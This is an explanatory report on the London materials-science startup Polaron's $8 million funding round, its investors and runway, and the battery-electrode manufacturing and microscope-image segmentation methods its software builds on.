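# Polaron's $8 million funding round and its AI for materials science

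## What problem is Polaron trying to solve?

Polaron, a London-based spin-out of Imperial College London, makes software that learns from microscope images how a manufacturing process shapes a material and how the material then performs. In February 2026 it raised $8 million, in a round led by the fund Racine2, to build what it calls an "intelligence layer" for materials science, according to Tech.eu's *Polaron completes $8M funding round for materials science intelligence* (2026).

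Many engineering materials look uniform to the eye but not under a microscope. A metal is made up of crystal grains, and a fired ceramic usually has small holes in it. The arrangement of grains, particles, pores and defects inside a material is its microstructure. A material's behaviour depends on its microstructure as well as its ingredients, so two batches with the same composition can perform differently if one dried faster or was rolled at a higher pressure. Materials scientists think of this as a chain in which processing determines the microstructure, which in turn determines performance. Silverman, in *AI spinout Polaron to accelerate design of advanced materials*, quotes Sam Cooper, one of Polaron's three founders, calling this process-structure-performance relationship "the Holy Trinity of the advanced materials world".

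Polaron started with batteries, and a lithium-ion battery electrode shows every link of the chain. An electrode is a porous layer, about as thick as a human hair, on a sheet of metal foil. A battery has two, the cathode and the anode, with a thin porous separator between them and a liquid electrolyte soaking all three layers. Lithium ions travel through the liquid from cathode to anode when the battery charges, and back when it discharges.

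*Numerical Design of Microporous Carbon Binder Domains Phase in Composite Cathodes* (Ge, Boyce and colleagues, 2023) describes a cathode as having three constituents, or phases. Most of the solid is active particles, which store the lithium. A mixture of carbon, which conducts electrons, and a polymer binder, which holds the layer together, lies between them. Pores filled with electrolyte make up the remaining 30–40% of the volume. An active particle is useful only if ions can reach it through the pores and electrons can reach it through the solid, so the arrangement of all three phases matters as well as their amounts.

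### Making an electrode

Factories make electrodes on a continuous line, using the foil as a conveyor belt that can run at 100 metres a minute. *Opportunities for real-time process control of electrode properties in lithium-ion battery manufacturing* (Hallemans, Dechent and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into mixing, coating, drying and pressing.

Mixing combines the active powder, whose particles are 1–10 micrometres across, with carbon black, binder and a solvent to make a thick slurry, which Ingenia's *Better batteries, crunchier biscuits* likens to porridge. The aim is to spread everything evenly, and small changes in procedure can decide whether that happens. In *Chemical staining for fundamental studies and optimization of binders*, Zankowski, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found large clumps of carbon and binder in graphite anodes that they had mixed in their standard way. When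 they doubled the concentration of the cellulose binder solution in the first mixing step, then diluted the slurry to the same final recipe, the large clumps disappeared and the coating's electrical resistivity fell by 14%.

Coating spreads the slurry through a slot onto the foil in a wet layer 80–500 micrometres thick. The layer is harder to keep even on faster lines, and the edges tend to come out too thick. Thick edges can crack later under the rollers. They can also cause a mismatch between the cathode and anode that makes metallic lithium build up inside the cell, which ages the cell faster and is a safety problem.

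Drying evaporates the solvent in a long row of ovens and, according to Hallemans and colleagues, uses about 90% of the energy that the four steps consume. Much of the damage to the structure can also happen during drying. If the solvent leaves too quickly, binder migrates to the top of the coating, where it blocks the pores, and too little stays at the bottom to glue the layer to the foil. *Binder migration during drying of lithium-ion battery electrodes* (2018) described a consensus that temperature, air flow and pressure in the dryer significantly affect the final microstructure. Slow drying avoids the problem but is expensive. Zankowski and colleagues give oven lengths of 30–100 metres and a cost of roughly €105,000 per metre, so the longest ovens cost about €10 million.

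Pressing, or calendering, squeezes the dry coating between heated steel rollers, which shrinks the pores and improves the particles' electrical contact. Koh, Burrow and colleagues (2026) warn in *Advancing Battery Manufacturing* that pressing too hard fractures particles. Pressing also damages the binder. Zankowski and colleagues saw that a film of binder 10–15 nanometres thick covered nearly all of the graphite surface in their anodes before pressing. Pressing the coating to 30% porosity shattered the film, leaving patches that covered about a third of the particle surface inside the electrode. Commercial electrodes showed the same broken film.

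### What the pores cost

Porosity, the share of a material's volume taken up by pores, creates the central trade-off in electrode design. It affects energy density, which is the energy a battery stores per unit of volume or mass. Pores take up space without storing energy, so the relevant measure here is energy per unit of volume.

Raising the coating's porosity from 30% to 40% reduces its solid share from 70% to 60%, which removes one seventh of the material that can store energy. Some of the solid is carbon and binder, which store little or no energy, but with a fixed recipe their share falls in the same proportion. With the ingredient densities that Ge and colleagues list, and their cathode mix of 96% active material by weight, the active particles fall from about 63% of the coating's volume to about 54%.

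The same loss shows up as thickness. Faraji-Niri, Hidalgo and colleagues (2023), in *Data of physical and electrochemical characteristics of calendered NMC622 electrodes*, calculate porosity as 1 minus the coating's density divided by 4.458 grams per cubic centimetre, the density it would have with no pores at all. By that formula, 180 grams of coating spread over a square metre makes a layer 58 micrometres thick at 30% porosity and 67 micrometres thick at 40%. The energy is the same and the layer is one sixth thicker. (For a whole battery the penalty is smaller, since the foil, separator and casing take up space too and do not change. Energy per unit of mass also suffers less, because the extra pores add only the weight of the liquid in them.)

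The extra porosity lets ions move more easily. Lu, Bertei and colleagues (2020), in *3D microstructure design of lithium-ion battery electrodes assisted by X-ray nano-computed tomography*, scanned a cathode with X-rays, rebuilt it in three dimensions and simulated its discharge at several speeds, checking the voltage curves against real test cells. The cathode was 50 micrometres thick, but its pores wound so much that ions crossing it travelled more than twice that distance. At a rate that would nominally empty the battery in 48 minutes, the particles filled with lithium fairly evenly. At a 12-minute rate, the ions could not get deep into the electrode fast enough, so the reaction was concentrated near the separator and particles further back took up much less lithium than they could have held. A dense electrode can therefore have a higher nominal energy density but deliver less of that energy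 when the battery discharges quickly.

The same scan allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. Lu and colleagues fitted a power law linking the porosity of their cathode to its tortuosity factor, a measure of how much the shape of the pores slows transport. If that law held across the whole range, a coating at 40% porosity would conduct ions about 1.7 to 1.9 times as well as one at 30%. It probably does not hold exactly, because pressing changes the shape of the pores as well as their volume, but the estimate helps explain why a manufacturer might give up a seventh of the storage. The right choice depends on the product. Ingenia's example is a power tool, which needs its energy quickly and can go back on the charger, whereas makers of electric cars want both range and fast charging.

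They may be able to get some of both, because porosity describes only one aspect of the structure. In a second experiment, Zankowski and colleagues dipped freshly coated anodes in acetone before drying them, which made the binder settle near the foil instead of at the surface. The treated anodes had the same composition, thickness and porosity as untreated ones, but 40% lower resistance to ion flow. This is the best argument for designing microstructure, and it does not depend on anything Polaron has done.

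### Why the settings resist tuning

A manufacturer controls porosity and binder position only indirectly, through mixing times, oven temperatures, line speeds and roller pressures. Cooper told Silverman that hundreds of parameters need careful tuning in a battery electrode. Tuning them is difficult because they interact. Ions travel farther through a thicker coating, so it may need more pores and therefore gentler pressing. It also holds more solvent, so an oven schedule that suited a thin coating may push binder to the surface of a thick one. An engineer who finds the best temperature, fixes it, and moves on to pressure can end up with a recipe that no single change would improve, even though changing two settings together would.

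Testing the combinations soon takes many cells and a lot of time. On a pilot line at the University of Warwick, Faraji-Niri and colleagues varied three things: roller temperature (three values), porosity (three) and the weight of coating per square metre (two). They made three test cells for each of the 18 combinations, or 54 cells in all. The ageing test alone put each cell through 50 cycles of a nominal five-hour charge and two-hour discharge, which takes about two weeks. They kept the slurry recipe and the oven temperatures fixed. Ten settings with three values each would give 59,049 combinations. Nobody tests that many, and statistical methods can explore much of the range with far fewer trials, but with so many possibilities, engineers rely on experience to decide where to look.

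A recipe that works in one factory also may not work as well in another. Isaac Squires, Polaron's chief executive, told Ingenia that if a factory in Atlanta were copied exactly in Slovakia, its process would still need to be adapted.

So most recipes come from people who have made a lot of electrodes. In *Materials AI spinout Polaron raises $8 million in seed funding*, Mundell describes the usual approach as engineering instinct and rules of thumb, which can take years to yield an improved material. Mundell was writing for Imperial about its own spin-out, but Hallemans and colleagues give a similar account. They write that manufacturers arrive at their settings "by largely trial and error", with some use of computer models of the line, and then keep them fixed. Most checks on the electrode itself happen only after the end of a line that can be over 100 metres long. Since a fault can produce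 a lot of scrap before anyone notices, plants run slower than they could and dry the coating for longer than necessary.

Engineers use microscopes in this work, but less than the importance of microstructure would suggest. Tech.eu describes current practice as manual analysis with fragmented tools. Before anyone can measure a micrograph, someone has to label which pixels are particle, binder or pore. Finegan, Squires and colleagues (2022), including all three Polaron founders, criticise the common method of sorting pixels by brightness as highly variable in *Machine-Learning-Driven Advanced Characterization of Battery Electrodes*. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative inverse design for microstructure control in precursors* that engineers rarely treat microstructure as an explicit design variable, because it is hard to quantify, predict and optimise. In practice, engineers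 change the settings, build cells and test them, and often examine the microstructure only afterwards.

### Why not simulate the factory?

An obvious alternative is to use physics to model the slurry, the oven and the rollers, and predict the structure that results. Some of these models work reasonably well. *An Experimentally-Validated 3D Electrochemical Model Revealing Electrode Manufacturing Parameters' Effects* (2022) traced how slurry composition and degree of pressing change a cathode's performance, and identified the placement of carbon and binder as one of the main causes. Steve Kench, Polaron's chief technology officer, goes too far when he tells Silverman that today's best simulations can't handle complex manufacturing processes.

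A milder version of the complaint is fair. Cooper, Kench and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for the characterisation and design of electrode materials*, say that models of mixing, coating, drying and pressing take a lot of computing to run and are hard to validate. *Lithium Ion Battery Electrode Manufacturing Model Accounting for 3D Realistic Shapes* (2022) illustrates the difficulty of validation. Its simulation uses particles with realistic shapes and compares the resulting porosity and pore geometry with X-ray scans. But it takes the final thickness of the dried coating from the measured density and porosity of a real electrode, and it adjusts the forces between particles during drying to mimic a liquid turning into a solid. Because part of the result is built into the inputs, this is a sensible way to study an existing electrode but a weaker basis for predicting a new one. The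 binder is also hard to model because its features are too fine for many scans to resolve. Ge and colleagues note that most methods for generating an artificial binder phase rely on qualitative descriptions of its shape, which makes them difficult to check against experiment.

IEN Europe's *AI for Advanced Materials Design Wins Inaugural £1 Million Manchester Prize* reports, citing the founders' own research, that a physics simulation takes 12–48 hours per design, so 20,000 designs would take about 50 years. That total assumes each run takes around 22 hours and the runs go one after another. A company with many computers could run them in parallel and finish far sooner, but it would still pay for all 440,000 hours of computing.

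### The "intelligence layer"

Polaron proposes to skip most of the physics and learn the links in the chain from examples. The company's term "intelligence layer" has no technical definition. It refers to software that uses data a manufacturer already has, such as micrographs, process settings and test results, to help decide what to change next. According to Tech.eu, the software automates the measurement of microstructure. It also generates candidate structures and looks for the processing conditions that would produce them. Squires told The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* that the company goes "far beyond just taking images" and wants to speed up decisions.

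Squires's slogan, a layer "powered by the world's materials data", goes beyond what earlier accounts of the product support. According to Ingenia, Polaron trains a model for each customer on a small set of that customer's own images. Silverman reports that manufacturers can run the software on their own machines and keep the data private. This arrangement suits companies that keep their recipes secret, but it is closer to a separate tool for each factory than to a common store of knowledge. The shared version is best read as an ambition.

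Polaron's software takes a compound as given and helps work out how to mix, dry and press it. Processing cannot raise the limit that the compound sets on how much lithium a gram of active material can hold, but the microstructure determines how much of that capacity a working battery reaches, and how quickly. Much of the publicity about AI and materials concerns a different task, atomistic discovery, which means inventing new substances. *Mining Chemical Space with Generative Models for Battery Materials* (2025), for example, used a model called MatterGen to generate new lithium-containing crystal structures, then filtered them for stability and novelty. These structures are arrangements of atoms, at a scale thousands of times finer than the particles and pores in a micrograph.

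## Who invested the $8 million, and what is it for?

Polaron announced the round on 3 February 2026. Racine2, a French fund, led the round, and two other venture investors, Speedinvest and Futurepresent, joined, along with angels (people investing their own money) who work in industrial AI. According to Tech.eu, the company will use the $8 million to hire engineers, speed up the rollout of its generative design tools and meet demand from carmakers, energy companies and other manufacturers.

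Squires told Mundell that customers get value straight away from the models that measure and explain their materials. Mundell adds that designing new materials with the generative tools takes somewhat longer. So a good part of the money seems meant for developing the generative tools.

Polaron's *Senior Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from the day before the funding announcement, describes a browser-based product that lets engineers explore large microscope images and send them to machine-learning models running elsewhere. The company wanted someone to help design the underlying systems. This is ordinary software engineering that a company has to pay for if it hopes to move from a few customers to many.

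The investors gave similar reasons for investing. UKTN's *AI materials startup Polaron raises £6m* quotes Florian Obst of Speedinvest, who liked Polaron's focus on turning scientific insight into something a factory can make. Alix Trébaol of Serena, the firm that manages Racine2, told Mundell that the companies that can predict manufacturability will win in materials AI. Both firms had just bought shares in Polaron, so their praise is weak evidence about the product.

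### One round, several descriptions

Most reports of the round give the same sum in different currencies. UKTN converts $8 million to £5.85 million and rounds it up to £6 million in its headline. EU Startups' *London-based AI startup Polaron raises €6.7 million* (2026) gives the sum in euros. The exception is *Technology Developer Accelerator Programme (TDAP)*, a page from the Advanced Propulsion Centre (APC), which supports low-carbon vehicle technology in Britain. It gives the sum as £6.7 million, about $9.2 million at UKTN's exchange rate. This is probably the euro figure with a pound sign by mistake.

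Reports also differ on the type of round. Mundell and APC call it a seed round, an early sale of shares in a young company to outside investors, while Startup Mag calls it a growth round. "Growth" usually implies an established company with sales that wants to expand, which poorly describes a business that had nine employees and had been running trials a year earlier. Racine2 invests in both seed rounds and Series A rounds, which normally come next, so its involvement does not settle the matter. But Polaron does not appear to have announced an earlier venture round, so "seed" is the best description.

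Polaron did not publish its valuation or the size of the stake it sold. If the investors bought 20% of the company, the deal valued it at $40 million including the new money, and if they bought 10%, at $80 million. Polaron also did not publish how much each investor contributed, but Racine2 usually keeps its investments within certain limits. Tech.eu's *MGEN, makesense and Serena Capital launch €80 million impact fund* (2022) put them at €500,000 to €3 million per investment, while Impact France's *Racine²* gives a higher ceiling of €5 million. If Racine2 stayed within the higher ceiling, the other investors supplied at least €1.7 million of the €6.7 million round.

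### Racine2, Serena and Makesense

Imperial's article names Serena as the lead investor, while most others name Racine2. Both are right, because Racine2 (spelled Racine² by the fund itself) is a fund that Serena manages with Makesense. Serena's *Investment team* lists Trébaol as a senior associate working on Racine2, which explains how the same investor can appear under either name.

A third organisation, MGEN, started the fund, according to Racine²'s *Rapport d'impact 2024* (2025). MGEN is a French mutual insurer that began as a mutual for public servants and now covers more than 4.5 million people. Makesense is a non-profit association that trains and supports social entrepreneurs. Serena is a conventional venture capital firm founded in 2008. At the end of 2025, Racine² accounted for €87 million of the €870 million that Serena managed, according to Serena (2026).

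Racine2 is an "impact" fund, meaning it aims for a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. It invests in four fields: physical activity, everyday living, education, and the environment and its links with health. Its earlier investments include an online bank that keeps deposits out of fossil fuels, an app for new parents, and CarbonFarm, which uses satellites and AI to certify lower-carbon rice growing. In 2024 Racine2 received more than 1,060 proposals, held first meetings with more than 110 entrepreneurs and made two new investments.

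The fund scores each candidate from 0 to 4 on six criteria, including how serious the need is, how accessible the solution is and how good the evidence is that it works. Serena's *Publication sur le site internet d’informations en matière de durabilité* (2024) sets a pass mark of 2. Portfolio companies averaged 2.59 in 2024.

Racine2 also requires each company it backs to choose three to five impact indicators, with annual targets for three years, and to calculate its carbon footprint every year. A company outside France's "social economy" must also become a *société à mission*, a French legal status for a business that writes a social or environmental purpose into its articles. A London company cannot simply adopt a French legal status, so Polaron presumably agreed to some equivalent, if Racine2 kept the requirement. The coverage of the round does not mention Polaron's score or its indicators.

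Fund managers normally receive a share of the profits, known as carried interest. Half of the Racine2 team's share depends on the fund reaching its overall impact rating, and goes to charity if it falls short. This gives the team a financial incentive to reach the rating, though the fund does much of the scoring itself. A separate committee approves the indicators, and an outside firm audits each company's environmental and social practices before Racine2 invests.

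How well Polaron fits Racine2's aims is not obvious. Better batteries for electric cars clearly belong under the environment, where the fund's priorities include cutting emissions from industry and transport. But Racine2 also holds that all of a company's activities should serve the problem the company exists to solve, and Polaron wants to sell to anyone whose material has a structure worth measuring. Squires has mentioned jet-engine alloys, pill coatings and a conversation with a manufacturer of Oreos. The good a general-purpose tool does depends on how its customers use it, which the fund will have to judge as Polaron's customer list grows.

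Polaron is also an unusual investment for Racine2 because it is outside France. When the fund launched in 2022, Tech.eu reported that 80% of the companies the fund backed would be in France.

### From research group to company

Polaron's founders come from the same research group at Imperial's Dyson School of Design Engineering. Sam Cooper led the group, and Isaac Squires and Steve Kench were doctoral students there in 2021, according to Ingenia. In an alumni profile, Hedges writes that Squires lost patience with laboratory work after his master's degree and left academia to become a machine-learning engineer at the Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre, where he worked on projects in areas such as autonomous vehicles. He returned for a PhD because Imperial researchers were using generative models to design battery materials.

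Silverman traces the company's technology to Kench's doctoral thesis on using machine learning to characterise battery materials. The Faraday Institution, Britain's battery research institute, funded the project behind the technology with public money. Cooper also led a project with the Henry Royce Institute, the national institute for advanced materials, on how manufacturing settings affect the microstructure of energy materials.

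Cooper is now Polaron's chief scientist and has kept his post at Imperial. Several of his doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers work part-time for the company. This gives Polaron access to specialists it might struggle to hire full-time, but also means that people connected to the company wrote much of the published research on its methods.

Sources differ on when Polaron began. EU Startups, 150sec and the Faraday Institution all give 2023, and the Henry Royce Institute's *AI that rapidly designs advanced materials for next-gen batteries* (2025) dates the spin-out to November of that year. But Mundell wrote in 2024, in *AI spinout Polaron shortlisted for £1 million Manchester Prize*, that the founders had set the company up "earlier this year". They probably created it in late 2023 and launched it publicly a few months later.

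At the launch, Silverman reported that Polaron was raising funding. The company does not seem to have announced any venture money from that effort. In 2024 it won one of two "Moonshot" awards at Imperial's Venture Catalyst Challenge, a competition for 25 teams of would-be founders, and it reached the final of the Manchester Prize, a much larger contest.

The British government created the Manchester Prize to reward AI that serves the public good. Nearly 300 applicants entered the first competition. Each of the ten finalists, including Polaron, received £100,000, plus funding for computing and help preparing to meet investors. In March 2025 the judges gave Polaron the £1 million grand prize. Its two awards total about $1.5 million at UKTN's exchange rate, nearly a fifth of what the company raised in 2026, and did not dilute the founders' shares.

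### From pilots to paying customers

When Polaron reached the Manchester Prize final in 2024, it was still planning pilot studies. By the time it won, Squires was describing work with its "first manufacturing customers" in electric vehicles and batteries (Mundell, *Imperial AI spinout Polaron wins £1 million Manchester Prize*). In February 2026, Squires said the company had moved over the past year from early trials and "proof-of-concept work" to "full-fledged enterprise deployment".

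That phrase normally means that a customer's staff use the software in their regular work, under contract, instead of trying it out on one problem. Squires did not disclose revenue or the number of customers. The announcement included claims about the size of those customers and the improvements they had seen, but did not name the customers.

APC describes the same change and says Polaron moved from level 4 to level 8 in technology readiness. On this nine-point scale, 4 means that a technology works in the laboratory and 8 means that a complete system has passed its tests. APC runs the accelerator programme that Polaron went through and lists the rating as one of its highlights, so the rating is closer to a progress report than an independent assessment.

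A later job advertisement makes the change look more gradual. Polaron's *Forward Deployed Engineer (Batteries)* (2026), posted on 1 May, is for someone to work directly with battery customers. The duties include technical work on live projects with battery makers, helping to run pilot programmes, and doing custom analysis to help close contracts. Some customers may well use the software daily, but Polaron was still winning others one pilot at a time, with a fair amount of human labour in each. This is normal for a young company selling to industry, but it affects the economics because an expert's time costs more than copying software.

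The advertisement is also the latest dated news about the company. The new engineer would lead the technical side of a large grant-funded battery project with several partners, but the advertisement does not name the partners or the funder. No further funding round, major product launch or named industrial partnership has come to light since February.

Polaron's team has grown, but the reported headcounts differ. Squires told both Mundell and 150sec that the company had nine employees at the time of the round and that he planned to double that number, by the end of 2026 according to 150sec and within a year according to Mundell. The advertisement from the day before the announcement gave the team as 12, perhaps including the part-time researchers from Imperial. By May the team was 15, so by Polaron's own count it had added three people in three months.

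### How long will the money last?

Polaron has not published its spending, but the salaries in its job advertisements allow a rough estimate. It offers £55,000–70,000 for the battery engineer, and its advertisement *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* lists £85,000–130,000 for that post. The advertisement for the senior software post gives two ranges, £95,000–115,000 and £100,000–160,000.

If the average salary is £85,000, employer's tax and a basic pension contribution add about £13,000. Offices, computing, travel, recruitment and legal fees might add another £32,000, the least certain part of the estimate. The total is £130,000 per person per year.

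The table shows how many years £5.85 million would last at that cost, and at costs £30,000 lower and higher. The figures are based on Polaron hiring at a steady pace during the first year and then stopping, and they exclude customer revenue, grants and any money already in the bank.

| Size of team | £100,000 per person | £130,000 per person | £160,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 9 | 6.5 years | 5.0 years | 4.1 years |
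| Grows from 9 to 18 | 3.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.3 years |
| Grows from 12 to 24 | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |

The middle row matches the plan that Squires described, and on its central estimate the money would last until late 2028. In the bottom row, Polaron keeps hiring one person a month, the pace that the advertisements suggest for February to May, and the money runs out in early 2028. At the same cost per person, the £1.1 million from the Manchester Prize would have paid for a team of nine for about 11 months, which helps explain how the company managed before the round.

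Startups usually start looking for new investors at least six months before they need the money, so without substantial revenue Polaron would probably be raising again between mid-2027 and mid-2028. By then investors will expect customer contracts and renewals as well as prizes and promising pilots.

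## How does software measure a material from a microscope image?

The part of Polaron's software that customers can use straight away turns microscope images into measurements. The images usually come from a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and records how many come back from each point. To see inside an electrode, a technician cuts through it, often with a beam of ions, and images the flat cut face. Heavier elements usually look brighter, so in a typical cathode the metal-oxide particles are light grey, while the carbon, binder and pores are dark.

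An image 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, with each pixel covering 50 nanometres, shows a piece of electrode 100 by 50 micrometres. According to an Imperial College London page about one of Cooper's projects, such an image needs enough resolution to show the smallest relevant feature, enough area to represent the material, and enough contrast to tell the phases apart. One technique rarely provides all three. A 50-nanometre pixel is too large to show the finest details of the carbon and binder. An SEM can resolve about 10 nanometres, according to Finegan and colleagues, but with pixels that small, an image with the same number of pixels would cover only 20 by 10 micrometres, enough for just a few particles.

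### Labelling every pixel

Labelling each pixel as active particle, carbon and binder, or pore is called segmentation.

The simplest method is to choose brightness cutoffs, counting anything darker than one value as pore and anything lighter than another as particle. Finegan and colleagues advise against it, partly because it works badly at the boundaries between materials. A pixel that straddles a bright particle and a dark pore is mid-grey, so this method may label it as a third phase. Small errors at the edges also distort the measured area. In the example image, a particle 5 micrometres across is 100 pixels wide, and if its outline is one pixel too far out all the way round, its measured area is 4% too large.

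Interactive segmentation uses labelled examples instead of cutoffs. The software first calculates numbers called features for every pixel, such as the average brightness around it, the strength of nearby edges and the local texture, each over several distances. A person then paints a few strokes on the image to label examples of particle, binder and pore. The software uses the painted pixels to train a classifier, which predicts a pixel's label from its features. The classifier is usually a random forest, a large set of small decision trees whose most common prediction becomes the label. It labels the whole image, the person paints corrections over its mistakes, and the software retrains it.

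Free programs such as Weka and ilastik have worked this way for years, and Cooper's group at Imperial built on them. *SAMBA* (Docherty, Squires and colleagues, 2023) puts the method in a web browser and speeds up the painting. As the user moves the cursor, Segment Anything, a model that Meta trained to outline objects in 11 million images, suggests a region to label. Meta did not design the model for micrographs, so its choice of outline may be wrong, and the user can switch between three sizes. A random forest still does the final labelling, and SAMBA can highlight the pixels whose labels are least certain, which are good places to add more strokes. The paper describes the tool but does not test its accuracy.

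Better painting does not help when brightness, edges and texture are the wrong things to measure. The flat face of a particle and the wall of a pore behind it can be the same grey, and a person tells them apart partly from the shapes around them. In *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation*, Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper (2024) gave the classifier some of that context by adding image features from DINOv2, a model trained on about 140 million pictures without human labels. This raised the score on microscope images of human T-cells from 0.40 to 0.81. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the labels, so a perfect match scores 1. Two regions of equal size that score 0.81 share about 90% of their area.

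DINOv2 gives one description for each block of 14 by 14 pixels, which is too coarse for a hairline crack. The 2024 method sharpened the description by shifting the image a pixel or two in several directions, running the model each time and averaging the results. This worked but was slow, and doubling an image's width and height made it take about 16 times as long.

In *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025), Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper replaced the repeated runs with a small neural network that sharpens the features in one pass. They trained it on 2,000 ordinary photographs, and it needs no further training for micrographs. With it, a laptop can calculate the features and train the classifier for an image of about 2,000 by 1,000 pixels in under 10 seconds. The table gives their scores on three sets of images after a person had labeled either 4 or 22 images from each.

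| Images | Older features, 4 labelled | With DINOv2, 4 labelled | Older features, 22 labelled | With DINOv2, 22 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel alloy | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Human T-cells | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Copper ore | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The gain is large where context matters, as with the nucleus of a cell, and tiny for copper ore, which the older features already separate well from the resin around it. The scores include the training images, although the painted strokes covered only part of each one. (The paper also defines the score in a way that ignores missed pixels, which is probably a slip in the wording.)

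Docherty and colleagues also compared their method with MicroNet, a larger neural network that its developers had trained on micrographs. With four nickel-alloy images, the new method scored 0.75 after 20 seconds, using painted strokes that covered about a fifth of the pixels. MicroNet performed poorly with strokes alone. With every pixel labelled, it reached 0.80 in about four minutes, and Docherty and colleagues expect it to outperform their method if it trains for longer. Their conclusion that the new method outperforms networks of this kind is therefore too strong. The new method is quicker to set up, which suits a researcher who keeps changing materials, especially as labelling every pixel of a large micrograph can take days. A factory that images the same electrode on the same microscope every week could justify doing that labelling once to train the larger network.

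None of these scores is for a battery. The 2025 paper shows results for a cathode with and without the DINOv2 features. Judged by eye, the result with them looks clearly better at separating material in the cut surface from material behind it, but the paper gives no score for the cathode.

### Why electrodes are hard to label

When a cut passes through a pore, the image shows the wall at the back of the hole, so pixels that should count as pore show particle or binder instead. Microscopists often soak porous materials in resin to fill the holes before cutting. Cooper, Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Methods—Kintsugi Imaging of Battery Electrodes* that this does not work for most electrodes because some of the pores are only nanometres wide and the resin is too chemically similar to the battery materials.

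They instead filled the pores with platinum inside the microscope to make them stand out. They named the method after the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery with precious metal. In a conventional cathode, the method showed that some cracks in the active particles were empty while others seemed to contain something, perhaps carbon and binder. This matters because electrolyte can carry ions more easily along an open crack than a blocked one.

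Other groups have since improved the contrast further. *Seeing the invisible* (2026), from INL, a nanotechnology laboratory in Portugal, describes how researchers there filled pores several micrometres deep with platinum and then built a three-dimensional image slice by slice. Zankowski and colleagues stained the binder in anodes with silver and bromine, which helps distinguish it from the graphite particles, since both contain carbon. Both methods add laboratory work before the software is used. But if two phases have the same brightness and texture in the original image, labelling more of it by hand may not be enough to separate them.

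A classifier can also fail when the microscope changes, because image brightness depends on the detector, the beam settings and how much electric charge builds up on the sample. Docherty and colleagues note that researchers often change their equipment, and that labelling images and retraining a large network each time is a substantial burden. A manufacturer with several plants could mistake a difference between microscopes for a difference between electrodes.

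Any mistake in the labels carries through to later results. Suppose a cathode is 30% pore and 63% active particle by volume, and the software labels a tenth of the pore area as particle because the pores' back walls show through. The measured porosity falls to 27% and the active share rises to 66%. A simulation based on those figures would overstate the cell's capacity by nearly 5% and would also overstate how hard it is for ions to move.

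### From labels to numbers

Once every pixel has a label, the easiest property to measure is the phase fraction, the share of the material that each phase takes up. If 600,000 of the 2 million pixels in the example image are pore, the porosity is 30%. In a material with the same structure throughout, a flat cut shows each phase in the same proportion, on average, as the full volume, so measuring phase fractions doesn't require three-dimensional data.

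Surface area, usually given per unit of volume, matters because lithium enters and leaves the particles where they touch the electrolyte. A digital volume consists of small cubes called voxels, and the quickest way to measure surface area is to count the cube faces on the boundary between two phases. On a curved surface, these faces form steps. For a sphere of radius r, they add up to 6πr² instead of the true 4πr², so an uncorrected count is 50% too high. Smaller voxels do not help, because the steps become smaller but more numerous. TauFactor, the Imperial group's free program for measuring microstructures, offers face counting and two alternatives. Its documentation recommends the "gradient" method for accuracy on curved shapes.

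To measure particle size, the software has to separate particles that touch and then find the width of each one. Lithium takes roughly four times as long to spread through a particle twice as wide. A flat image understates particle size because a cut rarely passes through the exact middle of a particle. If the particles are spheres of equal size, the circles in the cut are on average only 79% as wide as the spheres.

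The tortuosity factor separates the effect of the pores' shape on transport from the effect of porosity:

D_eff = D × porosity / tortuosity factor

D is the rate at which ions diffuse through open liquid, and D_eff is the effective rate through the porous electrode. With a porosity of 0.3 and a tortuosity factor of 3, D_eff is 10% of D. With a porosity of 0.4 and a tortuosity factor of 2, it is 20%. The rate doubles though porosity rises by only a third, because the shape of the pores also hinders the ions less.

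Straight pores that run through the layer have a factor of 1. If the pores slant so that ions travel twice the thickness of the layer, the factor is 4. The concentration difference that drives the ions is spread over twice the distance, which halves the flow. Pores with the same volume but twice the length also have half the cross-section, which halves the flow again. Narrow necks between wide pores raise the factor further without lengthening the path.

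TauFactor calculates the tortuosity factor by simulating diffusion. It applies a concentration difference across a segmented volume, calculates the steady flow through the pore voxels, and compares the result with the flow through open liquid. Kench, Squires and Cooper published the second version, which runs on graphics chips, in 2023. In the documentation's example, the program takes 13 seconds to find that a battery electrode has a tortuosity factor of 2.74 and an effective diffusion rate 13.1% of the rate in open liquid. Together, these values imply a porosity of about 36%. The tortuosity factor in a second direction is 2.76, so the pores are about equally open in both directions.

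This calculation needs a three-dimensional volume, because pores that look closed off in a flat image may connect above or below it. The volume can come from an X-ray scan, from a series of cuts, or from software that generates it from a flat image. In a volume built from cuts, the gap between slices is often larger than the width of a pixel, which makes the voxels (3D pixels) longer in one direction. Version 1.2 of TauFactor 2, from around the start of 2025, added a solver for these voxels and a check on whether a phase connects from one side of the volume to the other, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of TauFactor 2*. The developers were still updating the code in May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms.

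### When is one image enough?

Even perfect labels describe only the piece of material in the image, and another cut a millimetre away would give a slightly different porosity. If a phase takes up a fraction φ of the material, and the image contains N effectively independent regions, the standard error of the measured fraction is

√(φ(1−φ)/N)

With φ = 0.3 and N = 400, the standard error is 0.023. The 95% range extends about twice that far on either side, or ±4.5 percentage points.

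N is much smaller than the number of pixels, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same particle or pore. If all 2 million pixels in the example image were independent, the range would be an unrealistic ±0.06 points. If the structure instead behaves like independent squares about 70 pixels wide, the image contains about 400 of them. Halving the error takes four times the area, so a manufacturer would need about 8,000 independent regions, or 20 images of this size, to reach ±1 point.

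N is hard to work out. The older approach is to divide an image into smaller pieces and see how much they vary. *Prediction of microstructural representativity from a single image* (Dahari, Docherty and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called ImageRep that uses pairs of pixels instead. For each distance, it calculates how often both pixels in a pair belong to the phase. At zero distance this is φ, or 30% in this example. Far apart, the two pixels are independent and it is φ², or 9%. How quickly the figure falls from 30% to 9% gives the size of an independent region, and so N. One image gives only a rough estimate of this, so ImageRep widens its range by an amount that the researchers worked out from computer-generated samples of 77 materials.

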